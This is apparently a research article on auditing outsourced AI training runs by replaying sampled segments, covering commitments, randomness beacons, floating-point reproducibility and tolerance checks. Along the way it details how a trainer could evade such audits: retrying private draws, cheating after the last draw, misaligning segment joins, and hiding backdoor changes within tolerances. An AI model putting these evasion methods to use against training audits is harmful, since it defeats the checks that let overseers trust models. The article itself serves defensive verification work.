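The researchers also tested scientists who reversed the signs of some gradients or trained on corrupted data throughout the run. The spot check caught all of these runs, because replaying nearly any segment would have exposed them. SciCheck also screens statistics the scientist reports about each step, but this screening did not separate fabricated runs from honest ones, so catching them depended on the replays. For a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated, Nguyen and colleagues recommend replaying 29 segments, which would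 take one to four seconds for their small networks.

The spot check limits how much of a run a scientist can fake, but it does not show that every segment is real. With 10 replays, the chance of catching a single tampered segment depends on the length of the run. It was 12% for the convolutional network, whose run had 83 segments, and 1.5% for the perceptron, whose run had about 660. Raising the chance to 95% for the convolutional network would mean replaying 79 of its 83 segments.

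The experiments tested only one way of forging a record, on networks far smaller than a language model. A cleverer forgery might pass a replay more often. But neither limitation affects the chance that a random sample includes a particular segment.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of calculation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian facilities to make weapons. A facility may hold hundreds of fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, and an operator could replace some with dummies. Instead of measuring all of them, inspectors can measure a random sample of size

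$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

rounded up to a whole number. $N$ is the number of items, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is willing to accept, and $d$ is the smallest number of items that the operator would have to falsify.

The formula follows from the limit $(1-q/K)^d$. The sample misses each falsified item with probability $1-n/N$, so the chance that all $d$ escape is roughly $(1-n/N)^d$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample size. The result is slightly too high, because the true chance that all $d$ escape is a little lower. Krieger and Burr report in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is never more than three items. For a training run with 10 bad segments in 1,000, the formula gives 259 replays, one more than necessary.

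Inspectors can choose $d$ because a weapon needs a minimum amount of material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, the usual power reactor fuel. Dividing this quantity by the amount in each item and rounding up gives $d$.

Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. Each contains 5.2 kg of uranium-235, so an operator would have to replace at least 15 of them to obtain 75 kg. For low-enriched uranium the agency aims for a 50% chance of detection, and the formula gives

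$$n = 100\left(1-0.5^{1/15}\right) \approx 4.5$$

Inspectors therefore measure five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into weapons, the target is 90%.

Inspectors lose this advantage when a single item contains enough material for a weapon. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, consider a pond with 500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 9 kg of plutonium. Emptying one is enough, so $d = 1$. A 50% chance of detection requires checking 250 assemblies, and a 90% chance requires 450. In another example, the pond holds 2,500 assemblies with only 2 kg each, so a diverter has to take material from at least four. A 90% chance of detection then requires checking 1,094 assemblies, or 44% of them. This would take about 53 hours of measurement, which the researchers consider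 unrealistic.

A diverter can also take a few rods from each of many assemblies, which is harder to detect but means falsifying more items. In the pond with 500 assemblies, one available camera detects a theft only if at least 30% of an assembly's rods are missing. A diverter who stays below that level has to take rods from at least four assemblies. Inspectors can catch this 90% of the time by checking 219 assemblies with a slower, more sensitive instrument and the other 231 with the faster camera.

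A trainer can record any change to the weights as the result of a single training step, whereas a fuel assembly with 2 kg of plutonium cannot yield 8 kg. An auditor who wants to rule out a planted backdoor therefore has to assume that only one step was falsified ($d = 1$). The inspectors' formula then gives $n = N(1-\beta)$, which means replaying 95% of the run for a 95% chance of catching the cheat.

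For some cheats, an auditor can set a higher $d$. If the concern is a provider skipping work to save money, the client can decide to ignore savings below 20%. A provider who saves at least 20% makes at least 200 of the 1,000 segments bad, so 14 replays are enough. A strict limit on how far one update can move the weights might also raise $d$ for backdoors, but the auditor would need to know how large a change a backdoor requires.

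### Whether repeating the audit helps

Liu and Sharma write that their system rejects bad training runs with "amplifiable probability". In cryptography, amplification means repeating a test until a cheater is very unlikely to pass every time. If one test catches the cheater with probability $c$, the cheater passes $m$ independent tests with probability $(1-c)^m$. If each test catches the cheater half the time, the chance of passing 10 tests is about one in a thousand.

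How well spot-checking works for training depends on how many segments are bad. If 100 of 1,000 segments are bad, an audit of 10 segments catches the cheat 65% of the time, and three such audits, or 30 replays, catch it 96% of the time. If only one segment is bad, each audit has a 1% chance of catching it, and reaching 95% takes 299 independent audits. That is 2,990 replays, almost three times the work of replaying the entire run, because different audits often pick the same segments. An auditor who avoids repeats still needs 95 audits, which cover 95% of the run.

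The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove also depends on the number of false steps. They set an upper limit on the chance that a run with at least $k$ false steps passes. If the auditor replays each step with a probability of 1%, the replays miss all $k$ of them with probability $0.99^k$:

| False steps | Chance that replays catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
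| 459 | 99% |

The fingerprints do not improve the odds of catching a trainer who records altered weights as the result of a step, because the altered weights have a valid fingerprint too.

In experiments, Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly over the run. When the changes were at amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, their system caught them almost every time while replaying only 1% of the steps. Detection depends heavily on the even spread. Suppose a trainer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to poison a model in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If 250 batches contain one document each, replaying 1% of the steps catches the cheat 92% of the time. If all 250 documents are in one batch, where they may work less well, the chance of catching it is 1%.

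Repeated spot checks help against a trainer who tampers with many separate runs. If the trainer makes one false step in each of 100 runs and an auditor replays 1% of every run, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one false step. By the time the auditor catches one, some of the tampered models may already be in use.

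## Commit first, then draw the challenges

The formulas for catching a cheat apply only if the trainer cannot predict which segments the auditor will replay. A trainer who knows the ten segments in advance can compute those ten honestly and falsify any number of the other 990 without the auditor finding anything. The trainer must therefore commit to the entire record before learning which segments were drawn.

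### The order of an audit

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit of outsourced fine-tuning in five phases, and Su and colleagues use nearly the same sequence. In outline:

1. Before training, the two sides publish the training rule. It includes hashes of the starting weights and the data, the order of the batches, the random seeds, all settings, the number of steps and the length of a segment. It also fixes how the auditor will draw segments and how large a difference counts as a failure. A trainer who can write the rule afterwards can declare whatever it did to be the plan, and every replay will match.
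2. The trainer runs the training and records it, saving a full checkpoint after each segment. Without these checkpoints, the auditor has to start from the initial weights, and the trainer can blame rounding for any difference at the end. If the checkpoints leave out the optimizer state, the trainer can later supply whatever state makes a false segment come out right.
3. The trainer commits to the whole record by publishing its Merkle root and the hash of the finished model. A trainer who commits only after the draw can move the cheat to a segment that the auditor did not draw.
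4. The auditor draws the segments, using random numbers that did not exist when the trainer committed. If the numbers existed earlier, the trainer may have known them, and the commitment gives no protection.
5. The trainer opens those segments, and the auditor checks them against the root and replays them. A trainer who may decline to open a segment will "lose" exactly the files that would expose the cheat, so a missing file has to count as a failure.

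Scientists can still experiment when they have to publish the rule first. In the framework of Nguyen and colleagues, a scientist can try out designs freely and posts a "blueprint" only for a run that somebody else should verify. The blueprint fixes only that attempt. If the run fails, the scientist can post another blueprint, and the ledger keeps both with their verdicts.

A trainer can also cheat through the rule itself. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the program that computes each update, because a program with training data built into it could teach the model things that appear in none of the declared batches. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that a trainer can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers used to set the initial weights. One remedy is to take the seed for those weights from a public source of randomness after the trainer has committed to the rest of the rule.

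Xia and colleagues tested what happens when the commitments are incomplete. If the records left out the hash of the training rule, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed. If they left out the batch hashes, the provider could use undeclared batches, and if they left out the hash of the checkpoints, it could forge a checkpoint in the last segment.

Their protocol also fails the run if a file is missing, but leaves the result undecided if there is a crash on the auditor's side. After a crash, the auditor should go back to the same segments. A new draw would give the trainer another chance to escape detection, and a trainer who can cause crashes could force new draws repeatedly.

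The researchers tried the sequence on a language model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted three faults: a false error figure at step 19, a misreported update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. After the commitment, the auditing program drew ten steps, favouring those with unusual reported statistics. The first seven passed, and the program rejected the run at step 35. It had also drawn step 51, but stopped before reaching it. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

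### Where the random numbers come from

The simplest source of randomness is the auditor, who can draw the segments with an ordinary random number generator once the trainer has committed. The 7-billion-weight test worked this way. Other people then have to trust the auditor, because they cannot check how the draw was made. A bribed auditor could tell the trainer in advance which segments will be checked, and a hostile one could keep drawing until an honest segment happens to fail.

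Two rivals can reduce this problem with a hash. Before training, the auditor picks a secret number and publishes its hash. After the trainer publishes the Merkle root, the auditor reveals the number, and both sides compute the draw from the number and the root. The trainer cannot know the number during training, and the auditor cannot choose it to suit the root because its hash was published first.

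The auditor can still leak the number, or refuse to reveal it after working out that the draw is unwelcome. *SoK*, a survey of public randomness protocols by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, describes a similar problem when several parties each contribute a secret number. Whoever reveals last can compute the result before the others and withhold their number if they dislike it. The others can't distinguish this from a lost connection. An audit therefore needs a rule for what happens when someone fails to reveal a number.

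Another option is a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. The survey compares three kinds:

- A single organisation can run the beacon, as the US standards agency NIST does. Users have to trust it, because a dishonest operator can publish numbers that look random to everyone else but that the operator can predict with a secret key. China would have little reason to accept a US government beacon for checks on its own training runs.
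- Stock prices and the hashes of new blocks on a blockchain need no operator, but insiders can influence them. Traders can make unusual trades, and the miners who produce blocks can withhold one they dislike.
- A group of independent organisations can produce the numbers jointly, so that the beacon remains secure even if some of them are dishonest.

The beacon drand is of the last kind. Each value requires contributions from a minimum number of computers, which must be more than half of the group. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls fewer computers than this learns nothing about future values. An attacker who controls enough of them can compute every future value but cannot change any. That limit does little to protect an audit, because a trainer who knows the draw in advance can avoid it. The group can make such an attack harder by regularly replacing its members'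 key shares, which makes stolen shares useless.

drand also advises users to identify values by their round number and not by the time. An attacker who disables enough of the other computers could become the only one able to complete the next value, and could hold it back while already using it. If an audit uses "the first value published after the commitment", a trainer in this position could look at the value, rearrange the cheat and only then commit. It is safer to name the round in advance and require the commitment well before that round is due.

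In the full protocol of Xia and colleagues, the auditor first acknowledges the commitment and then takes the next drand value. Writing $b$ for that value and $R$ for the hash that closes the trainer's record, the seed for the draw is

$$\text{seed} = H(b \,\|\, R)$$

Su and colleagues also combine the trainer's commitments with a later block hash or beacon value. Including $R$ gives each record its own draw, so a trainer who has prepared several records could wait for the beacon value and then present one that escapes detection. Xia and colleagues therefore state that their guarantee holds only if the provider cannot choose among several commitments or beacon rounds. In a small test, they used a real drand value to select steps from a 20-step run in which only step 7 was false. The value selected steps 6, 7 and 13, so the run failed the check.

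A third option is to compute the draw from the commitment itself, without outside randomness. The trainer hashes the Merkle root, and the output determines which segments to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation years later, and nobody has to be online at the right moment. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and many proof systems rely on it. But the trainer can also do the calculation before publishing anything.

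### A trainer who can try again

If a trainer can work out the draw in private and does not like it, the trainer can change something in the record to get a new draw. Nobody sees the failed attempts, so they carry almost no penalty. Retrying is a bigger problem for spot checks than for most cryptographic proofs, because a cheater is much more likely to pass on any given attempt. In most cryptographic proofs, a false proof has so little chance of passing that even billions of attempts would fail.

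Suppose the auditor replays each segment with probability $p$, and $d$ segments are bad. One attempt escapes with probability $(1-p)^d$. Let $E$ be the average number of attempts until one escapes. The trainer always makes a first attempt, and if it fails, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^d$, the trainer is back at the start and needs another $E$ attempts on average. So

$$E = 1 + \left(1-(1-p)^d\right)E$$

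and solving for $E$ gives

$$E = \frac{1}{(1-p)^d}$$

With an audit rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Bad segments | Chance that one attempt escapes | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 299 | 5% | 20 |
| 458 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

The same formula applies to single steps if the auditor draws steps instead of segments.

A provider with one bad segment rarely needs a second attempt. Retrying mainly helps when the cheating is spread across many segments, which spot checks would otherwise catch. The provider who skips 20% of the work leaves 200 of the 1,000 segments false, and an auditor who replays 10 segments catches this 89% of the time. If the provider can redraw the challenges in private, it needs only about nine attempts on average to get a draw that misses every false segment.

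An attempt can be very quick. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong study spot checks on the use of finished language models. They found that a cheater using the small model GPT-2 could get a new draw in about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, without running the model again. At that speed, 23,000 attempts would take about five minutes. Training records are larger and would take longer to hash, but a trainer who changes one checkpoint only has to recompute the hashes that depend on it.

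Making the trainer commit before it sees the random draw removes this advantage. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that each piece of work must also have only one valid commitment, because otherwise the trainer can submit several and keep the one that passes. An auditor can enforce this by registering each run before it starts and counting an abandoned run as a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues allow new attempts, but each one requires a new run, and anyone who reads the public ledger can see the earlier failures. With 10 replays, a scientist who fabricates 10% of a run passes about 35% of the time, and so would need about three submissions on average to pass. The ledger discourages cheating only if readers look at the failures and hold them against the scientist.

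### Draws that come before the run is over

Drawing segments only at the end of a run means storing every checkpoint until then. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues have the scientist commit after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The scientist then learns which segments from that epoch the verifier wants and deletes the rest. For their small networks, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

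The researchers point out that this saving comes with a weakness. The verifier replays a fixed total of ten segments, so once all ten have been drawn, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

In the run of 1,000 segments, this gives the trainer a lot of room to cheat. Ten random draws divide the other 990 segments into 11 stretches, counting those before the first draw and after the last. All 11 have the same average length, so an average of 90 segments come after the last draw. If the run has 25 epochs of 40 segments each, there is a 66% chance that no draw falls in the final epoch. In that case, the trainer knows before the final epoch begins that it can cheat there without being checked.

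A trainer who waits for this moment takes no risk, because they can stay honest if the tenth draw has not come up by the start of the final epoch. A late change is also more likely to survive in the finished model.

The experiments with SciCheck did not test this. The program drew all ten segments at the start of each run, and the simulated cheaters did not look at them.

For a future version, Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently. This would fix the problem, because the last segment would be as likely to be drawn as the first. But the number of replays would vary, and if each segment had a 1% chance of being drawn, about one run in 23,000 would have no replays. Drawing a fixed number of segments from every epoch would also work, provided each draw comes after that epoch's commitment.

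Even if the draws are independent, a trainer who learns their results during the run can act on them. If the auditor draws a bad segment in the third epoch, the trainer can claim a hardware fault, abandon the run and start again, losing only three epochs of work. This is another reason to count abandoned runs as failures. But honest runs crash too, so the trainer needs a way to resume from the last committed checkpoint without a new draw for the segments already committed.

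### Segments that do not join up

A trainer can also cheat between segments. In the earlier example with a single weight, the trainer recorded 12 instead of 4 as the result of step 3, and a replay of that step exposed it. Now suppose that the record stores a separate start and end for every step. The trainer can give the correct result for step 3 and simply begin step 4 somewhere else:

| Step | Recorded start | Target | Replay gives | Recorded end | Match |
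|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | **12** | 8 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | yes |

The weight jumps from 4 to 12 between steps 3 and 4, but replaying checks only the steps themselves. Every step passes, so an auditor who replays the whole run will find nothing wrong.

The auditor therefore has to check that each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended, which requires comparing hashes but not replaying any training. For 1,000 segments, the hashes of all starts and ends come to 64 kilobytes, so the auditor can check all 999 joins instead of a sample. The two hashes at each join must be identical, with no allowance for rounding, because the trainer should have saved one state and used it as both the end of one segment and the start of the next.

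The start and end of the run need the same treatment. The first state must be the declared starting model, and the last must be the model the trainer delivers.

Su and colleagues avoid the comparison by storing each boundary state only once. When fine-tuning changes only some of the weights, their protocol also requires all the others in the returned model to equal those in the declared starting model. Otherwise, a provider could tamper with weights that the record does not cover.

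SciCheck does not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended. Besides adding that requirement, it should record the optimizer state at the end of each segment. Its record now contains the weights and the optimizer state at the start of a segment, but only the weights at the end. If the verifier compares only the weights, a scientist could still replace the optimizer state between segments and, with Adam, use this to steer the training.

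Once the segments have to join up, the trainer in the example must record the jump from 4 to 12 as part of some step. If the auditor draws that step, replaying it will expose the jump.

### An audit at every step

Liu and Sharma apply the same order to every step. Their system is meant for research, where readers have to trust that a model's authors used the data they describe. While the model trains, a program on the trainer's computer writes a certificate that anyone can check later. The program also carries out the replays, so readers don't have to repeat any training, but they do have to trust the program.

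The certificate begins with a number that is valid for one run only, along with hashes of the starting state and the update rule. For each training step, the program then does the following:

- It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
- It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state after the update.
- It computes a random number from the run's own number, the previous record and all of these fingerprints.
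- If the random number is below 0.01, it replays the step. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

The random number depends on the result of the step, so the trainer has to commit to that result before finding out whether the program will replay it. The program also checks that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended. It signs every record and includes a hash of the previous record, so no one can remove or reorder records later. The program replays a step while the data are still at hand, so the trainer does not need to store thousands of checkpoints.

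The records also contain hashes of short overlapping passages from each batch. A reader can use these to check whether a particular text, such as a benchmark question, was in the declared training data.

Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $Q$ that has far fewer columns. It then hashes the result, called a sketch. For example, take a row of four weights and let $Q$ be a single column with ½ in every place. The sketch of the row is then half the sum of its weights. Changing one weight changes the sketch, so someone who wants to hide a change has to alter at least two weights, such as by raising one and lowering another by the same amount.

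In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, a change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in the same row to stay hidden from the sketch, at least in exact arithmetic. This is because the researchers build $Q$ from random numbers, so any $l$ of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them cancels out.

Liu and Sharma prove that a run with at least $k$ bad steps passes with a probability of at most $\bar\varepsilon^{\,k}$. Leaving out the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography,

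$$\bar\varepsilon = 1 - p\,\frac{g}{n}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of replaying a step, $n$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter. Since $g$ cannot exceed $n$, $\bar\varepsilon$ is never smaller than $1-p$. At $p = 1\%$, the theorem allows a run with one bad update to pass at least 99% of the time.

For a change that the sketch does not register, the guarantee is much weaker. A replay can then reveal the change only through the one randomly chosen weight. In a model with 2 billion weights, if a hidden change has to alter at least 1,000 of them, the guaranteed chance of catching a bad step is

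$$0.01 \times \frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 5\times 10^{-9}$$

or one in 200 million. Even if all 100,000 steps of a run were bad in this way, the theorem would guarantee only a 0.05% chance of catching the trainer. The simple formula $0.99^k$ applies to changes that do show in the sketch.

In tests, the sketch did much better than this worst case. The researchers searched for changes to a 100-million-weight model that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts without altering the sketch. The sketch registered every change they report. Random changes that it missed had almost no effect on the model's output. This suggests that hiding a useful change is hard, but a cleverer search might still succeed.

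To rule out retries, the proof assumes the verifier accepts only one attempt for each run number and rejects any run the trainer abandons. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical anyway. They write that if the verifier checks 1% of steps, a trainer would need $1/0.01 = 100$ full training runs on average to get one that passes.

The formula for retries shows that this is true only for a cheat with about 458 bad steps. With one bad step, a cheater needs 1.01 runs on average. The figure $1/p$ is the average number of steps between checks and doesn't measure how many runs a cheater needs.

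Retrying might not require a full run either. In this system, the draw for each step depends on the record of that step. A trainer who could compute the draws privately could redo one bad step until it escaped, and then continue. For 458 bad steps, that would take about 463 single-step attempts, less than 0.5% of the work in a run of 100,000 steps. The computation needed to retry therefore gives little protection. The system relies instead on the trainer being unable to compute the draws without the program.

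The program, however, runs on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted the program's secret keys could compute the draws in advance or sign a false certificate. The researchers describe a proof system that shows mathematically that the program ran correctly, but it is slow. For practical use, they scramble the program so that its keys are hard to find.

To test the scrambled version, they asked an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 to forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they do not claim the program is completely secure. A provider with a lot of money at stake, or a government, could try for much longer. A trainer might also start several runs and show the verifier only one, unless the verifier registers each run before its first step.

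The main advantage of the system is its low overhead. For a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system works best when training is split across several chips, because it can do some of its copying while the chips exchange data. Checking a certificate needs only one ordinary processor core and a small, constant amount of memory.

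Liu and Sharma also tried an earlier method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, which looks for statistical traces of the declared data in the model. In their detection tests, where the changes to the data were spread evenly over the run, this method could not reliably detect added data.

Another test altered the weights in a single step, but it measured only whether the sketch changed. This check can help catch someone who swaps the weights after the program has recorded them, but not a trainer who records the altered weights as the result of the step.

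### What the order can and cannot change

Making the trainer commit before the challenges are drawn stops it from cheating in a segment it knows won't be checked. It does not make the auditor more likely to draw the bad segment. If only one of the 1,000 segments is bad, an audit of 10 still has a 1% chance of catching it, however good the beacon and the commitment are.

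## Deciding whether a replayed step was honest

An auditor who draws the segment containing a false step still has to recognise the step as false. This can be difficult because rounding often makes an honest replay differ slightly from the record. The auditor must not mistake such a difference for cheating, or let a trainer pass off a deliberate change as rounding.

Either the trainer and auditor do exactly the same arithmetic, so that any difference counts as a failure, or the auditor accepts differences up to a tolerance. Identical arithmetic makes training slower, while a tolerance lets a cheater hide changes that stay within it.

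### Why honest replays differ

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Suppose a computer kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The result would depend on the order:

- Adding from left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again.
- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

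Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. A training step contains a huge number of sums, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits many of them among thousands of small processing units. If it adds their results in whatever order they finish, the total can change from one run to the next. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DASH* for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. They computed the same gradients ten times from identical inputs, and the largest difference averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention.

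Software can make a chip add in the same order every time, but a different model of chip may divide the work differently and so add in a different order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where one machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different machines agree to the last bit. An auditor whose chips differ from the trainer's needs reproducibility.

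### Making both sides compute the same numbers

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early method for different GPUs. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer. Most disagreements are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. But suppose they round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and the two runs diverge from there.

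To prevent this, the trainer keeps a log of which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice. But copying every choice would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 2. So the trainer logs a direction only for values near the halfway point.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. The researchers tested it by training an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

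The main drawback was the amount of storage needed. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, even with very small batches, so 100,000 steps would need two terabytes. The auditor used only about 20 of the millions of entries logged for each step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. A trainer who knows which chip the auditor uses could also choose the rounding direction in these close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

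Newer methods avoid the log by fixing the order of the arithmetic. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, this slows the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work to make the fixed-order calculation up to 1.28 times faster. The slowdown for a whole training run should be smaller than 37.9%, because they say that making other operations deterministic usually adds little computing time. Xia and colleagues used deterministic arithmetic to exactly reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

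Making different kinds of chips agree costs much more. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any of its roughly 81,000 training steps on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer, and should get exactly the published result. The model was trained with RepOps, a software library that also underlies *Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes between trainers. RepOps does the following on every chip:

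- It adds numbers in the same fixed order.
- It always rounds after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, although some chips can do both with a single rounding.
- It treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so.
- It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The built-in generators on different chips give different numbers for the same seed.

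On 48 GPUs, this training ran at about a fifth of the speed of an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard software. Hashing the model after every step reduced that to about 15% of the optimised version's speed. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, which Donaghy and colleagues had switched to in order to save time. With the more common 16-bit numbers, the reproducible version was 12 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine with eight GPUs.

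If the replay uses arithmetic identical to the original run's, the auditor can compare hashes. A single changed bit makes a replay fail. An honest step always passes, so the auditor gets no false alarms, even if they have to replay 95% of a run to find one false step.

### Comparing gradients within a tolerance

Su and colleagues let the trainer use ordinary, fast arithmetic and accept small differences. Instead of comparing the weights, as Proof-of-Learning does, their system OVIG compares gradients:

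1. The auditor replays the segment and gets a set of final weights.
2. The auditor computes the gradient at these weights, and again at the final weights in the record, using the same batch of data.
3. The auditor subtracts one gradient from the other, entry by entry, and also expresses each difference relative to the size of the entry.
4. The auditor sorts the differences and compares them with preset limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The segment fails if any limit is exceeded.

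Using many percentiles helps because a single overall distance can hide a change confined to a few entries. Gradients have the advantage that they respond most to changes that matter for the training objective. If $\delta$ is a small change to the weights $W$ and $g$ is the gradient, then

$$g(W+\delta) - g(W) \approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. Two changes of the same size can therefore produce very different gradient differences. This also suggests a weakness. In a direction where $H$ is close to zero, a trainer could move the weights a long way with little effect on the gradient for that batch. An auditor could guard against this by comparing the weights as well.

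Su and colleagues set the limits by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They took the largest difference they saw for each gradient entry, computed the percentiles of these differences, and multiplied the percentiles by a safety factor of three. Replaying a short stretch at the start of training is enough, because honest differences are usually largest there. But limits set at the start may be looser than necessary near the end, when a planted change is more likely to survive.

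### How often honest segments fail

Without the safety factor, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed in any of the seven configurations tested. With the safety factor, the researchers applied limits from one setting to another, changing the dataset, input length, layers being trained or auditor's GPU. On average, 0.055% of honest segments failed. The highest rate was 1.1%, when limits set on mathematics problems were applied to general instructions.

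These rates are per segment. If failures are independent, the chance that an honest run fails is:

| Honest segments that fail | Run fails with 10 replays | Run fails with 950 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.433% | 4.2% | 98% |
| 0.055% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The false-alarm rates measured for OVIG are low enough for an audit of 10 segments, but not for a search for one false step. Such a search would need a rate of around 0.001%, which tests of this size cannot establish. Even if none of 1,000 honest segments fail, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

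An auditor can reject fewer honest runs by first examining failed steps more closely. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor repeats the calculation at ordinary precision, then repeats it at higher precision if the result is unusually far from the original. This clears honest steps in which rounding errors grew. But a cheater could trigger the second check on purpose and hide a dishonest change within its tolerance, so passing shows only that a step is plausible.

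### What OVIG's 0% attack success means

Su and colleagues tested five kinds of cheating. In the first four, the provider did one of the following:

- left out a tenth of each batch
- reused an old gradient
- secretly calculated at lower precision
- altered the input data

They tested each on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Every test run had 1,000 segments, 200 of them false, and the auditor checked all 1,000. Every false segment failed and every honest one passed. The false segments were easy to recognise because their gradient differences were typically hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits.

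In the fifth test, the provider knew the check's limits and tried to push the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as they allowed. The researchers chose 100 examples for each model where the right answer was only slightly ahead of another, so a small push might have been enough. With no check, the provider changed 86% of the answers of the language model Qwen3-4B and all the answers of two classifiers. With OVIG's limits, it changed none, because the cheating passed the check but had too little effect to change an answer.

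A check on the distance between weights did worse as segments got longer. On Qwen3-4B, no attacks succeeded against it with one-step segments, but 13% succeeded with 100 steps and all succeeded with 2,000. No attacks succeeded against OVIG at any of these lengths. However, the researchers tried only one way of staying within the limits, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer state.

The 0% therefore applies only to segments that the auditor replays, and doesn't measure the chance of drawing a false one. The summary of OVIG also gives a figure of 14.3% extra computation, calculated separately for a run of one million steps, divided into 500 segments, of which a committee of five replays 25. At this audit rate of 5%, a provider with one false segment escapes 95% of the time. To deter cheating, Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the provider loses if caught. If the extra computation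 keeps growing in proportion to the number of replays, an audit rate of 95% would add about 270% to the computation needed for training.

### How much a loose tolerance lets through

Nguyen and colleagues set SciCheck's tolerance separately for each auditor, using that auditor's own honest run. For their convolutional networks, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance that the replay moved the weights.

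At 0.84, a trainer can alter the final weights of a segment by up to 84% of the distance covered by 50 honest steps, in any direction, and still pass. A trainer can also skip work. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, the largest share of steps that can be missing is about the square of the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Share of steps that can be missing | In a segment of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
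| 0.05 | 0.25% | none |
| 0.65 | 42% | 21 |
| 0.84 | 71% | 35 |

The partly fabricated segment that passed in SciCheck's tests met a tolerance of 0.65. Even with loose tolerances, about 3% of the honest convolutional runs failed the spot check, because some auditors had seen unusually small errors in their own run and set their tolerance too low.

Comparing results at more points leaves less room for cheating. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation inside a network. Across different devices, the typical error in an operation was between one in a million and one in 100,000, and it did not build up systematically from layer to layer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides training into blocks that each cover a few layers for a few steps. The provider records what passes between the blocks, so the auditor can compare intermediate results as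 well as the final weights.

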